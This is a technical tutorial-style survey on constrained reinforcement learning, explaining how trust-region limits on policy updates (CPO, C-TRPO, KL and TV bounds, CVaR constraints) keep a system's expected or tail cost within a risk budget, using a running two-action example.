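# Trust-region conditions for keeping a risk budget satisfied across policy updates

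## Cost budgets, policy updates and what a guarantee can promise

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that later actions receive more reward. Engineers use this method to control robots and to shape chatbots' answers. Often the operator also sets a maximum for a second number, the harm the system does. This maximum is the risk budget, and any adjustment can cause the harm to exceed it. A trust region limits how much the system's behaviour may change in one adjustment, and trust-region conditions are the mathematical conditions under which this limit keeps the harm within the budget, or close to it.

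### The constrained decision process

A system's policy, written π, is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in every state the system may be in (for a language model, every prompt). An episode is one complete run, such as a robot's attempt to cross a room or a chatbot's reply to one prompt. At each step the system receives a reward, and it may also incur a cost, a number that the designer attaches to events that ought to be rare. The expected cost J_C(π) is the total cost of an episode, averaged over all the episodes that π could produce. The expected reward J(π) is defined the same way.

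Tasks with no natural end need a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a cost t steps ahead by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at step 100 counts as about 0.37, and a cost of 1 at every step adds up to 100. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) discounts costs this way over an endless run, while *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds up undiscounted costs over a fixed number of steps, so a budget of 5 means different things in the two papers.

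With these pieces the problem takes one line:

maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A constrained Markov decision process limits a policy's expected cost to a budget d. Researchers usually credit this formulation to Altman's 1999 work, and it remains standard in papers as recent as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If each episode that contains a violation incurs a single undiscounted cost of 1, and other episodes incur none, the expected cost is the probability of a violation, and d = 0.05 allows violations in one episode in twenty. Most work allows a positive budget, but *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets d to zero, which rules out unsafe states altogether because costs cannot be negative.

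### Why the best update for reward can break the budget

The discussion from here on uses one example. A system is allowed to violate a rule in at most 5% of its episodes. Its operators have watched 1,000 episodes under the current policy and counted 30 violations. A training algorithm has produced a candidate policy that should earn more reward.

Suppose each episode is a single choice between a cautious action, which never breaks the rule, and a bold action, which earns more but breaks it one time in ten. The current policy takes the bold action with probability 0.3, so its true violation rate is 3%. Maximising reward alone would mean always taking the bold action, for a violation rate of 10%. The best policy within the budget takes it half the time. That policy is random, which is typical. Zheng and Ratliff (2020) note in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary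 decision process always has a deterministic optimum, while a constrained one may not. The policy also uses the whole budget, so even a slight underestimate of the bold action's risk would put the system over.

Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation need not reproduce the constrained solution, a general point made in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Suppose the bold action earns 1 unit more than the cautious one and each violation subtracts λ units from the reward. The bold action's net advantage is then 1 − 0.1λ, so the best policy is always bold when λ is below 10 and always cautious when λ is above 10. No fixed λ makes the half-and-half policy the unique best choice. Algorithms that adjust λ during training can do better.

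The problem also occurs in less artificial settings. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017) had algorithms tune the insulin doses of a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The reward penalized low blood sugar twice as heavily as high blood sugar. Even so, over 200 trials, a standard reward-maximizing algorithm often returned policies that made dangerously low blood sugar more prevalent. The best doses were close to doses that caused frequent lows, and daily outcomes varied so much that the two were hard to distinguish with a modest amount of data. An algorithm that had to pass a statistical test before changing the treatment did not increase the prevalence of lows in any trial.

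Repeated updates can make constraint violations much more common. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to propose sequences in a synthetic test that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control on the updates, the share of proposals that violated the constraints quickly rose above 80%. For chatbots, helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict within a single request. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user asking for help with a potentially harmful activity, where a more helpful answer is also more harmful.

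### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Slack is the budget minus the current policy's cost. In the two-action example it is 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02, enough to raise the probability of the bold action from 0.3 to 0.5. This calculation assumes that the 3% cost is known exactly. An operator who has only the 30 violations in 1,000 episodes should instead subtract an upper confidence bound on the cost (a value that the true cost exceeds only with small probability), which makes the slack smaller.

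Suppose the proposed policy takes the bold action with probability 0.5. The total variation distance (TV) between the old and new policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities, here ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2.

The likelihood ratio is the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's. It is 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.67 for the bold action and 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71 for the cautious one. Prinster and colleagues build their method on the fact that weighting each old episode by its ratio gives an estimate of the new policy's cost before anyone has run it. All 30 violations followed the bold action, so each now counts as 1.67, and the estimate is 50 violations in 1,000 episodes, or 5%. This requires that the environment stays the same and that the old policy gave some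 probability to every action the new one may take.

KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities. KL(new‖old) takes log(new/old) and averages it over actions drawn from the new policy; KL(old‖new) takes log(old/new) and averages over the old policy's actions. For the proposal above, with natural logarithms, the two come to 0.087 and 0.082, which makes the distinction look pedantic. It matters once an action is rare under the old policy, as when the bold action goes from a probability of 0.001 to 0.1:

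| Measure | Bold action from 0.3 to 0.5 | Bold action from 0.001 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.20 | 0.099 |
| Likelihood ratio of the bold action | 1.67 | 100 |
| KL(new‖old) | 0.087 | 0.367 |
| KL(old‖new) | 0.082 | 0.100 |

The change in the right-hand column is smaller than the other by TV but more than four times as large by KL(new‖old). If the old policy had never taken the bold action, KL(new‖old) would be infinite, while KL(old‖new) would be only 0.105. A limit on KL(new‖old) therefore prevents the new policy from taking actions for which the old data hold no evidence, but a limit on KL(old‖new) allows them.

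A trust region of radius δ is the set of policies whose divergence from a reference policy is at most δ. Achiam and colleagues use KL(new‖old), averaged over the states that the old policy visits, and *CSPO* (2026) restates their update in the same form. In the two-action example, a limit of 0.01 on KL(new‖old) lets the probability of the bold action lie between roughly 0.24 and 0.37. Every policy in that range has a violation rate below 4%. A radius of 0.1 admits probabilities up to about 0.51, where the system breaks the budget. Whether a radius is safe therefore depends on the slack and on how much cost the newly favoured actions incur.

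The choice of reference policy also matters, because small steps add up if each trust region surrounds the latest policy. Three steps of the largest size that δ = 0.01 permits raise the probability of the bold action from 0.3 to about 0.505, slightly over the budget. Chittepu and colleagues instead measure KL from a fixed reference, normally the model before reinforcement learning. Prinster and colleagues cap the likelihood ratio against a safe reference policy, whose cost they assume to be within the budget. A cap of β on every ratio also keeps KL(new‖old) at or below log β. *SafeAdapt* (2026) certifies a region of the policy's parameters as safe on a set of demonstration data, then projects each update back into that region, instead of using distance as the criterion.

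### The budget and the chance of error

A statistical guarantee involves two small probabilities that are easy to confuse. The budget d is the largest fraction of the system's future episodes that may contain a violation, here 5%. The error probability η is the allowed chance that the procedure approves a policy whose true violation rate is above 5%. A longer test can reduce η, but it doesn't make the system safer, which is what meeting a lower d requires.

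Notation makes the confusion worse because papers use δ for different quantities. In *SMC-ES* (2026), a method for synthesizing control policies, δ is the error probability, and the policy is guaranteed with confidence at least 1 − δ to fail in at most a fraction ε of scenarios. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* calls a policy "(1 − δ)-safe", where δ is the violation budget. Zheng and Ratliff call an algorithm "δ-safe", where δ is the probability of error. Achiam and colleagues use δ for the radius of the trust region, which is its only meaning here.

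The probability η applies to the algorithm that turns data into policies. A given policy either keeps to the budget or does not, so, as Thomas and colleagues insist, it makes no sense to call that policy safe with probability 95%. If the operators collected many independent data sets and ran the same algorithm on each, then with η = 0.05, at most one data set in twenty would, in the long run, lead to the release of an over-budget policy. When the evidence is insufficient, the algorithm may return "No Solution Found", and the operators keep the old policy.

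Under this definition, an algorithm that releases a new policy for only one data set in ten can still meet η = 0.05 even though half of those policies are over budget. An operator who receives a new policy from it therefore faces even odds of exceeding the budget. An algorithm that never releases a new policy meets every η but is useless.

### Four promises

Some results contain no η. Achiam and colleagues prove that after one of their updates, the expected cost is at most d plus a term that grows with the square root of δ. They assume that the old policy's cost and cost advantages are known exactly. An action's cost advantage is how much more future cost it brings than the policy's average action in that state. In the running example, this means assuming that the true rate is known to be 3%, but the operators only have a count of 30.

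That difference probably explains why later papers give conflicting descriptions of the method. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists it among algorithms that ensure safety only at convergence. Zheng and Ratliff write in their introduction that its safety is approximate and comes only after enough learning, but about a page later they write that it is safe throughout training. Each description has some basis. The theorem bounds the cost after every update, but only when its quantities are known exactly, and an implementation has to estimate them.

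A weaker kind of data-based guarantee holds only on average over draws of the data. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the policy they deploy is at most the user's tolerance plus a term that depends on how sensitive the chosen cap on the likelihood ratio is to a change in one data point. With a tolerance of 5% and a loss between 0 and 1, the extra term is 0.95 times that sensitivity. Because the average is taken over the calibration data as well as future prompts, a procedure can meet the 5% tolerance even if its policies violate the rule in half of all episodes for one data set in ten, as long as they never violate it for the other nine.

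A guarantee that holds with probability 1 − η for one update rules out that procedure whenever η is below 0.1. Chittepu and colleagues aim for this kind of guarantee. They train a candidate language model on one part of the data, test it on the rest, and release it only if an upper confidence bound on its harmfulness is low enough. But a limit that holds with high probability may not hold on average. If the rate is 5% for 95% of data sets and, at worst, 100% for the others, the average is 9.75%. The guarantee also covers only one release, and each further update brings a new chance of error.

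The operator of a system that keeps learning while in use would want the strongest of the four guarantees, control with probability 1 − η over all updates. Zheng and Ratliff define this to mean that, with probability at least 1 − δ (η in the notation here), every policy the algorithm executes is within the budget. They assume that the designer knows how actions change the state and has a safe policy to start from. Vignola and colleagues prove the same kind of guarantee for systems with unknown dynamics, but they need a prior model good enough to certify at least one policy with some slack. They argue that without such prior knowledge, nobody can certify any policy as safe, not even the first.

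Several weaker claims have similar names. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that most theoretical results cover only the final policy. This limit is explicit in SB-TRPO, which assumes that training takes place where violations do no damage. Other methods keep the average cost of all the policies used during training within the budget. According to *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), an algorithm with that property can be fully unsafe in half of its episodes.

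Before accepting the proposal, the operators with 30 violations in 1,000 episodes therefore need to determine how far the new policy can move from the one that produced those episodes before its violation rate could exceed 5%. They also need to decide which of the four guarantees that limit must provide.

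## How a limit on policy change bounds the change in expected cost

Suppose for now that the operators know the current violation rate is exactly 3%, and that they can compute any other average under the current policy without error. They want to know how far the violation rate could rise if the new policy stays within a given distance of the current one. One way to answer this is to compare the probabilities of whole episodes under the two policies. Another is to compare the policies' actions in each state and trace the consequences, which takes more work but uses what the operators know about which actions make violations more likely.

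### Comparing whole episodes

A policy and its environment together give every possible episode a probability. By the definition of TV, the violation rate cannot rise by more than the TV between the two distributions over episodes:

P_new(violation) ≤ P_old(violation) + TV.

Training algorithms usually limit KL instead of TV, and Pinsker's inequality gives TV ≤ √(KL/2). A KL of 0.01 between the episode distributions limits TV to at most 0.071, so a violation rate of 3% before the update can rise to at most 10.1%. Because TV is symmetric, this holds for either direction of KL. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same fact to replace one direction with the other in a bound on reward.

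The figure of 10.1% is pessimistic. Pinsker's inequality has to cover events of every probability, and the easiest events to shift are those with a probability near one half. Rare events need more KL for the same shift. To take advantage of this, sort all episodes into two classes, those with a violation and those without. Merging outcomes never increases KL, so if p is the old violation rate and q the new one,

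q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(new‖old).

The left side of the inequality is the binary KL divergence. With p = 0.03 and a limit of 0.01 on the right, the largest q allowed is about 0.057. For small changes, q − p is at most about √(2p(1 − p)·KL). Pinsker's inequality amounts to replacing p(1 − p) with 1/4, its largest possible value, which makes the bound needlessly loose when p is 0.03.

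A limit on KL(old‖new) works the same way, with p and q exchanged on the left side. Starting from 3%, the highest possible violation rates are:

| Limit on the episodes' KL | Pinsker, either direction | Binary KL, new‖old | Binary KL, old‖new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.2% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 0.01 | 10.1% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| 0.1 | 25.4% | 13.3% | 17.1% |

If the old policy never violates the rule, a limit on KL(new‖old) ensures that the new policy never does either. A limit of 0.01 on KL(old‖new) would still allow the new policy a violation rate of up to 1%.

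The operators can also calculate a radius from their slack of 2 percentage points. By Pinsker's inequality, a radius of 0.0008 guarantees a rate of at most 5%. The binary KL allows a radius of 0.0057, about seven times as large. Both are far below 0.087, the KL(new‖old) at which the two-action system reaches its budget. In that system, moving probability to the bold action produces a violation only one time in ten, but the bound must also hold for a policy in which all the moved probability goes to violations.

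The bound loosens as episodes get longer. The KL between episode distributions is the sum of the KLs at the states visited, averaged over episodes, because the environment's transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel in the ratio. If the KL is 0.01 at each of 100 steps, the total is 1, and the binary bound rises from 5.7% to 48%. For KL(new‖old), the average is over episodes of the new policy, which the operators don't have yet. They can avoid this problem by limiting the KL in every state, or by using KL(old‖new), which averages over the old policy's episodes.

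### Following the change from state to state

A whole-episode bound grows with every change in behaviour, including a switch between two harmless actions. A bound based on cost advantages can depend mainly on changes that affect expected cost. It starts from an exact identity that researchers credit to *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002).

Let π be the old policy and π′ the new one, and let V(s) be the discounted future cost that the old policy would incur from state s. Let the new policy run an episode through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with costs c₀, c₁, c₂. At each step, compute

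c_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

This compares the cost of taking one step with the new policy, and then returning to the old one, with the cost of following the old policy throughout. On average, for a given state and action, it equals the cost advantage A_C(s_t, a_t). Multiply each term by γ^t and add them all up. Every V except the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, which leaves the episode's total cost minus V(s₀). Averaged over episodes, the total cost is J_C(π′). The average of V(s₀) is J_C(π), because both policies start from the same distribution of states. Therefore

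J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average of A_C(s, a) over s from ρ′ and a from π′,

where ρ′ is the distribution of states that the new policy visits, with a visit at time t weighted by γ^t. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because those weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), while probabilities must add up to 1.

The operators cannot use this identity directly, because they have no record of the states the new policy will visit. The surrogate replaces ρ′ with ρ, the corresponding distribution for the old policy, so it can be estimated from old episodes. Likelihood ratios correct for the new policy's choice of actions, which leaves the change in visited states as the only uncorrected difference.

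Extending the running example shows how this can mislead. Suppose the bold action now leads to another decision instead of breaking the rule by chance, and the old policy breaks the rule at that decision with probability 0.1. The old policy's violation rate is still 0.3 × 0.1 = 3%. The new policy takes the bold action with probability 0.4 and then breaks the rule with probability 0.13, for a true rate of 5.2%. The surrogate adds 1 percentage point for the extra bold actions, calculated using the old rate of rule-breaking, and 0.9 points for the extra rule-breaking, calculated using the old frequency of bold actions. It predicts 4.9%, which is within the budget. It misses the remaining 0.3 points, the product of the two changes (0.1 × 0.03), which arise because the new policy reaches the dangerous decision more often and also breaks the rule more often there.

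Because the error is a product of two changes, it shrinks faster than the step does. To bound it, let ε be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The surrogate's error is then at most

ε/(1 − γ) × the sum over states of |ρ′(s) − ρ(s)|.

Achiam and colleagues bound this sum with a new lemma. In any one state, the two policies' distributions over next states differ by at most twice the TV between their actions, if one adds up the absolute differences. A difference that arises at one step can persist through every later step, and the discounted weights of those steps add up to γ/(1 − γ). The sum is therefore at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average TV over the states that the old policy visits. Putting the pieces together gives their cost bound:

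J_C(π′) ≤ surrogate + 2γε/(1 − γ)² × average TV,

where the surrogate includes the old cost J_C(π). Pinsker's inequality, together with the fact that an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average, turns this into a bound in KL. If the average KL is at most δ, the last term is at most √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)².

Earlier bounds were looser and were stated for reward. Kakade and Langford's guarantee covered only policies that mix the old policy with another one in fixed proportions. *Safe Policy Iteration* (Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues, 2013) chose each update by maximizing a lower bound on the resulting improvement. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO, 2015) extended the mixture result to arbitrary stochastic policies by replacing the mixing proportion with a distance between the old and new policies. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) gives the TRPO penalty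 as 4γ·max|A|/(1 − γ)² times the largest KL(old‖new) in any state, where max|A| is the largest absolute advantage.

Achiam and colleagues recover these forms, up to constants, by replacing the average TV with its maximum and bounding ε by a second factor of TV. The average is more useful because practical algorithms limit the average KL over sampled states. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) had already applied an average-divergence bound of this kind to TRPO, with KL in the direction old‖new. However, the newer bound still contains one maximum, because ε is a maximum over every state, including states that the old policy never visits and therefore has no data on.

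### An update that keeps the budget and one that may exceed it

The bound leads directly to a safe update. Among all candidate policies, choose the one with the best predicted reward, subject to

surrogate + √2·γε/(1 − γ)² × √(average KL) ≤ d.

The left side is an upper bound on the new policy's cost, so any policy that satisfies the constraint is within the budget. The current policy always qualifies if it is within the budget, because its KL divergence from itself is zero. Achiam and colleagues subtract a similar penalty from the predicted reward, so reward never falls. The coefficient has to be large enough for every candidate policy, because ε depends on the new policy, which the algorithm has not yet chosen.

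The drawback is that the bound allows only small steps. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the coefficient of √KL is 1,400. Near the current policy, KL grows with the square of the change in the parameters, so √KL and the predicted change in cost both grow in proportion to the parameter change. With a fixed coefficient, a policy that has no slack left in its risk budget can therefore move only in directions that lower the predicted cost fast enough to offset the penalty. There may be no such direction, in which case the system stops learning.

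For this reason Achiam and colleagues drop the penalties and add a trust region. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), maximizes the predicted reward subject to two separate limits, surrogate ≤ d and average KL(new‖old) ≤ δ. TRPO had taken the same step from a penalty to a constraint, also to permit larger updates. The price is that the new policy's cost may now exceed the budget by as much as

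√(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)².

For γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the bound on the excess is 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost of any policy is at most 100, so the bound is vacuous. Reducing the bound to 1 requires a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The bound is loose partly because of the lemma about visited states. With these numbers, the lemma allows the sum of |ρ′(s) − ρ(s)| to reach 14, although this sum is at most 2 for any two probability distributions. The exact identity alone gives a tighter bound. It expresses the change in cost as 1/(1 − γ) times an average of quantities that never exceed ε, so a policy with ε = 0.1 cannot raise the cost by more than 10, whatever the KL divergence. At γ = 0.99, the trust-region term improves on this only when δ is below about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

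Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01 in their experiments, with budgets between 0.1 and 10. With ε = 0.1, the theorem would allow the expected cost to exceed the budget by up to 563. The theorem therefore cannot explain why costs stayed near the limit in those simulations unless ε was below about 0.002.

The factor 1/(1 − γ)² reflects the assumption that a single changed action may affect the whole remaining discounted future, but many systems recover sooner. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) considers systems that run indefinitely under a budget on their long-run average cost, where γ is effectively 1 and the discounted bound becomes infinite. The thesis replaces the discount factor with a measure of mixing, which is how quickly the distribution of states stops depending on where the system started. The bound is then small for a system that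 mixes fast, however long it runs.

*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combines a trust region with a safety margin. It limits the expected value of the highest single-step cost in an episode of H + 1 steps, and its constraint includes a worst-case margin of 2(H + 1)ε√(δ/2). For 100 steps with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the margin is 1.4, which is more than the entire range of a cost between 0 and 1. The printed margin also appears too small, because the paper limits the sum of the KLs over the steps, and passing from a sum of TVs to a sum of KLs requires another factor of √(H + 1). The margin is zero for an unchanged policy, because its ε is zero, but if an implementation uses one fixed estimate of ε, even the current policy may fail the constraint.

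### What CPO computes at each update

Solving CPO's optimization problem exactly is impractical for a neural network with thousands of parameters, so the algorithm approximates it in several stages. Some of these stages affect the expected cost more than others.

CPO first approximates the predicted reward and predicted cost as linear functions of the change in the parameters, and the KL as a quadratic function. The resulting problem takes little compute to solve, because its dual (an equivalent problem with one variable per constraint) has only two variables when there is a single cost. If every policy in the quadratic trust region has a predicted cost below d, CPO drops the cost constraint for that update.

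In the original two-action example, three full steps with δ = 0.01 would raise the bold action's probability slightly above 0.5. CPO takes the first two in full, reaching about 0.433, because the predicted cost is still below the budget. The cost constraint then shortens the third step so that it ends at 0.5, where the cost equals the budget. The surrogate is exact because the new policy cannot change which states the system visits, so the true cost does not exceed the budget.

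For a neural network, both approximations can be wrong. A step that satisfies the linear constraint may still violate the true surrogate constraint, and the true KL may exceed δ. CPO therefore runs a backtracking line search, which evaluates the proposed policy and shortens the step until the surrogate and the KL themselves meet the limits.

If the line search evaluated the two limits exactly, the full cost guarantee would hold for any step it accepted. The proof of the bound on the excess requires only that the new policy satisfy both limits, not that it be the best policy that does. Linearization could then reduce the reward gained without weakening the cost guarantee. In practice, CPO checks the limits using sample estimates, so sampling error can let through a step that violates them. This problem is separate from the excess that the theorem allows.

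When an update starts from a policy already over the budget, the trust region may still contain policies with a predicted cost below d, in which case CPO proceeds as usual. Otherwise, it ignores reward and takes the largest permitted step in the direction that lowers the predicted cost fastest, again followed by a line search. Suppose the bold action's probability has reached 0.6, for a violation rate of 6%. One recovery step with δ = 0.01 lowers the probability to 0.53, which leaves the violation rate over budget at 5.3%. The next update can lower the probability to 0.5. In longer episodes, the cost may rise even when the surrogate predicts a fall, because the shift in visited states can raise it. The bound on the excess over d doesn't apply to recovery steps, but they cannot raise the cost above its current level by more than the same worst-case term.

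Achiam and colleagues also recommend a safety margin. They add a nonnegative quantity to the cost and constrain the sum, so that the true cost stays below the constrained one. In most of their experiments, they added a learned model's estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. With exact values, such a margin guarantees that the policy stays within the budget only if the margin's expected total is at least as large as the worst-case excess. That excess can be 140 on a scale that ends at 100, which is too large to use as a margin, so in practice the margin is a heuristic.

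### A trust region that stops at the budget

CPO's trust region does not depend on cost. The cost constraint is a separate limit that affects an update only when the update reaches it. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) instead build the budget into the measure of distance. They call their algorithm C-TRPO, for constrained TRPO.

Let x be the current policy's slack and y the slack that a candidate policy would have. C-TRPO's exact distance from the old policy to the candidate is

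average KL(old‖new) + w·(x log(x/y) − x + y),

where w is a positive weight. The term in brackets is zero when y = x and grows without limit as y approaches zero. It acts as a barrier. However large the radius, a policy at or beyond the budget lies infinitely far away, so every trust region around a safe policy contains only safe policies. The old policy must have some slack to start with. Milosevic and colleagues also describe a logarithmic barrier, x/y − 1 − log(x/y), which has the same property.

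In the two-action example, an ordinary trust region with a radius of 0.1 on KL(old‖new) lets the probability of the bold action rise to 0.52, which gives a violation rate of 5.2%. With the barrier and w = 1, the same radius limits the probability to about 0.483 and the violation rate to about 4.8%. A larger radius would let the probability get closer to 0.5 but not reach it.

This guarantee is somewhat circular. Computing y requires the true cost of a policy that nobody has run, and an algorithm that had this cost could simply reject every policy whose cost exceeds d. The barrier's contribution is to change the shape of the trust region. As the slack shrinks, the region narrows in the direction of rising cost and stays wide in the others, so updates tend to move along the cost limit instead of straight into it.

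In practice, Milosevic and colleagues replace y with the slack that the surrogate predicts and reverse the direction of both terms. The KL becomes KL(new‖old), and the barrier in their experiments becomes y log(y/x) − y + x. As y goes to zero, this barrier no longer grows without limit but tends to x, the current slack. With a slack of 0.02 and w = 1, moving all the way to the budget adds only 0.02 to the total that the radius limits. A separate rule excludes candidates whose predicted cost exceeds the budget, but it allows a predicted cost equal to the budget, and the true cost may then be higher. The logarithmic barrier would still grow without limit in this reversed form.

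The same difference appears when the algorithm approximates the distance by a quadratic function. With the barrier used in the experiments, the approximation allows a predicted cost increase of up to √(2δx/w), which exceeds the remaining slack x when x is below 2δ/w. The algorithm then relies on the line search to avoid a predicted violation. With the logarithmic barrier, the limit is x√(2δ/w), so for δ = 0.01 and w = 1, no update could use more than about 14% of the remaining slack.

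Milosevic and colleagues prove that their practical update has a worst-case excess of the same form as CPO's, with δ reduced by the part of the radius that the barrier uses. If the barrier uses half the radius, the worst-case excess falls by about 30%. They multiply total costs by 1 − γ, so their formula contains 1 − γ where CPO's contains (1 − γ)², but this changes only the units. An excess of 140 on a scale of 100 becomes 1.4 on a scale of 1. The cost advantages in the formula should stay unscaled. The paper's definitions multiply them by 1 − γ too, and the printed bound can then fail even in a problem with a single state.

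One guarantee covers an entire training run. In the limit of infinitely small steps with exact gradients, the policy never leaves the safe set and converges to the best policy within the budget. The proof also assumes that the parameters can represent every policy, as a table with one entry per state and action can. It does not cover finite steps with a neural network. If a policy leaves the safe set, C-TRPO minimizes cost as CPO does, but it can wait until the cost has fallen to a chosen fraction of the budget (80% in the experiments) before optimizing reward again.

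### Several updates in a row

Over several updates, which updates are safe depends on when the operators measure the cost. If they measure it exactly after each update, the next one is safe as long as its worst-case cost increase is no larger than the current slack. If the cost rises by less than the worst case, the difference remains available for later updates, and if the cost falls, the slack grows.

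A designer who measures the cost only before the first update must assume that every update raises it by the maximum its bound allows. The sum of these increases must fit within the initial slack. For n equal updates, Pinsker's inequality gives the condition n√(δ/2) ≤ slack, where the radius δ limits the KL divergence between the episode distributions before and after each update. With a slack of 0.02, a single update may have a radius of 0.0008, but ten updates may each have a radius of only 0.000008, which is one hundred times smaller.

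The two-action example shows how much the measurements help. Suppose each update changes the policy by a TV of at most 0.005, which could raise the violation rate by at most half a percentage point. Without further measurements, four updates exhaust the slack of 2 points, even though the bold action's probability has risen to at most 0.32 and the true violation rate to at most 3.2%. With a measurement after every update, the operators see that each update raised the rate by only 0.05 points, so they can make 31 full-size updates, which take the probability to 0.455. After that, the steps must shrink along with the slack, and the probability approaches 0.5 without crossing it.

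CPO measures the current policy's cost at each update and uses it in the constraint, so its worst-case excess does not accumulate. After any number of ordinary updates, the cost is at most d plus the worst-case excess from the latest update. The excess can accumulate over a series of recovery steps, because each step may start from a cost that the previous one raised.

When the trust region is centered on a fixed safe reference policy, there is no need to sum the changes from successive updates. If the reference policy has a violation rate of 3% and every later policy stays within a TV of 0.02 of it, every later policy has a rate of at most 5%, however many updates the algorithm makes. This holds without measuring the policies in between, and moving away from the reference and back doesn't loosen the bound. If the region were centered on the latest policy instead, with no new measurements,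 the bound would count both the move away and the move back.

In exchange, the fixed region has a permanent boundary. In the example, it keeps the bold action's probability at or below 0.32, as with four unmeasured updates. A region based on the binary KL allows up to about 0.35. The best policy within the budget, which takes the bold action with probability 0.5, remains out of reach until the operators measure the cost of a new policy and make it the reference. For the discounted bound at γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, a slack of 1 would permanently keep the policy within a KL of 5 × 10⁻⁷ of the reference, which leaves almost no room for learning.

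A cap on the likelihood ratio, which Prinster and colleagues use, suits a fixed reference better when violations are rare. If no episode is more than β times as likely under the new policy as under the reference, then no event is either, and the violation rate is at most β times the reference's 3%. A cap of 5/3 keeps it at or below 5%. In the two-action example, this cap allows the bold action's probability to reach exactly 0.5, the best value within the budget, without further measurement. Over longer episodes, the ratios of the separate actions multiply, so guaranteeing a factor of 5/3 over 100 steps by capping each action separately requires a cap of about 1.005 on each ratio.

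## Budgets on rare, high-cost episodes

The running example counted every violation equally, but in many systems the damage varies. A warehouse robot might brush against a shelf in one episode and knock it over in another. An operator who limits only the average cost may accept a policy that occasionally causes severe damage, provided the costs of its other episodes are low enough to keep the average within the limit.

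### Two systems with the same average

Suppose two systems both have an average cost of 10 per episode, and their operators regard any episode costing more than 25 as a serious failure. The steady system costs 5 in half its episodes and 15 in the other half. The erratic system costs 5 in 98% of its episodes and 255 in the other 2%. CPO's constraint depends only on the mean, so for any given budget, either both systems satisfy it or neither does.

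A chance constraint limits how often an episode may be too expensive. If C is the total cost of an episode, ℓ the limit on it and d the share of episodes that may exceed the limit, the constraint is

P(C > ℓ) ≤ d.

The value at risk (VaR) at tail share d is the smallest cost that at most a share d of episodes exceed. The chance constraint holds exactly when the VaR is at most ℓ. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst share d of episodes, which equals

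CVaR = the minimum over v of v + E[max(C − v, 0)]/d.

| | Steady system | Erratic system |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 35 |
| Episodes above 25 | 0% | 2% |
| VaR, d = 5% | 15 | 5 |
| CVaR, d = 5% | 15 | 105 |
| VaR, d = 1% | 15 | 255 |

With d = 5%, the chance constraint accepts the erratic system. The erratic system has a lower VaR than the steady one because all its disasters fall within the 5% of episodes that VaR excludes, however large they are. Their size does affect CVaR, which averages over the worst 5% of episodes, here the disasters and some ordinary episodes. CVaR is never below VaR, so a policy whose CVaR is at most ℓ also satisfies the chance constraint.

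An operator could turn a chance constraint into a limit on expected cost by assigning a cost of 1 to each episode over ℓ, as the running example does for violations. But whether the next action takes an episode over ℓ depends on the cost so far, so the system's state has to include a running total. Also, only episodes over ℓ produce a nonzero cost, and at a rate of 2% there are about 20 of them in 1,000. Estimating CVaR directly from the worst 2% of episodes relies on equally few. The two trust-region methods below instead estimate the mean and variance of the cost from all the episodes, then infer the tail from those.

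### Inferring the tail from a Gaussian

Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, assume that the episode cost follows a Gaussian distribution. With mean μ and standard deviation σ, its CVaR is then

CVaR = μ + kσ, where k = φ(Φ⁻¹(d))/d,

and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. For d = 12.5%, the tail share in their experiments, k is about 1.65. The formula can err in either direction when costs are not Gaussian. For the erratic system it gives 68 at d = 12.5%, where the true CVaR is 45, but at d = 1% it gives 103 and the true value is 255.

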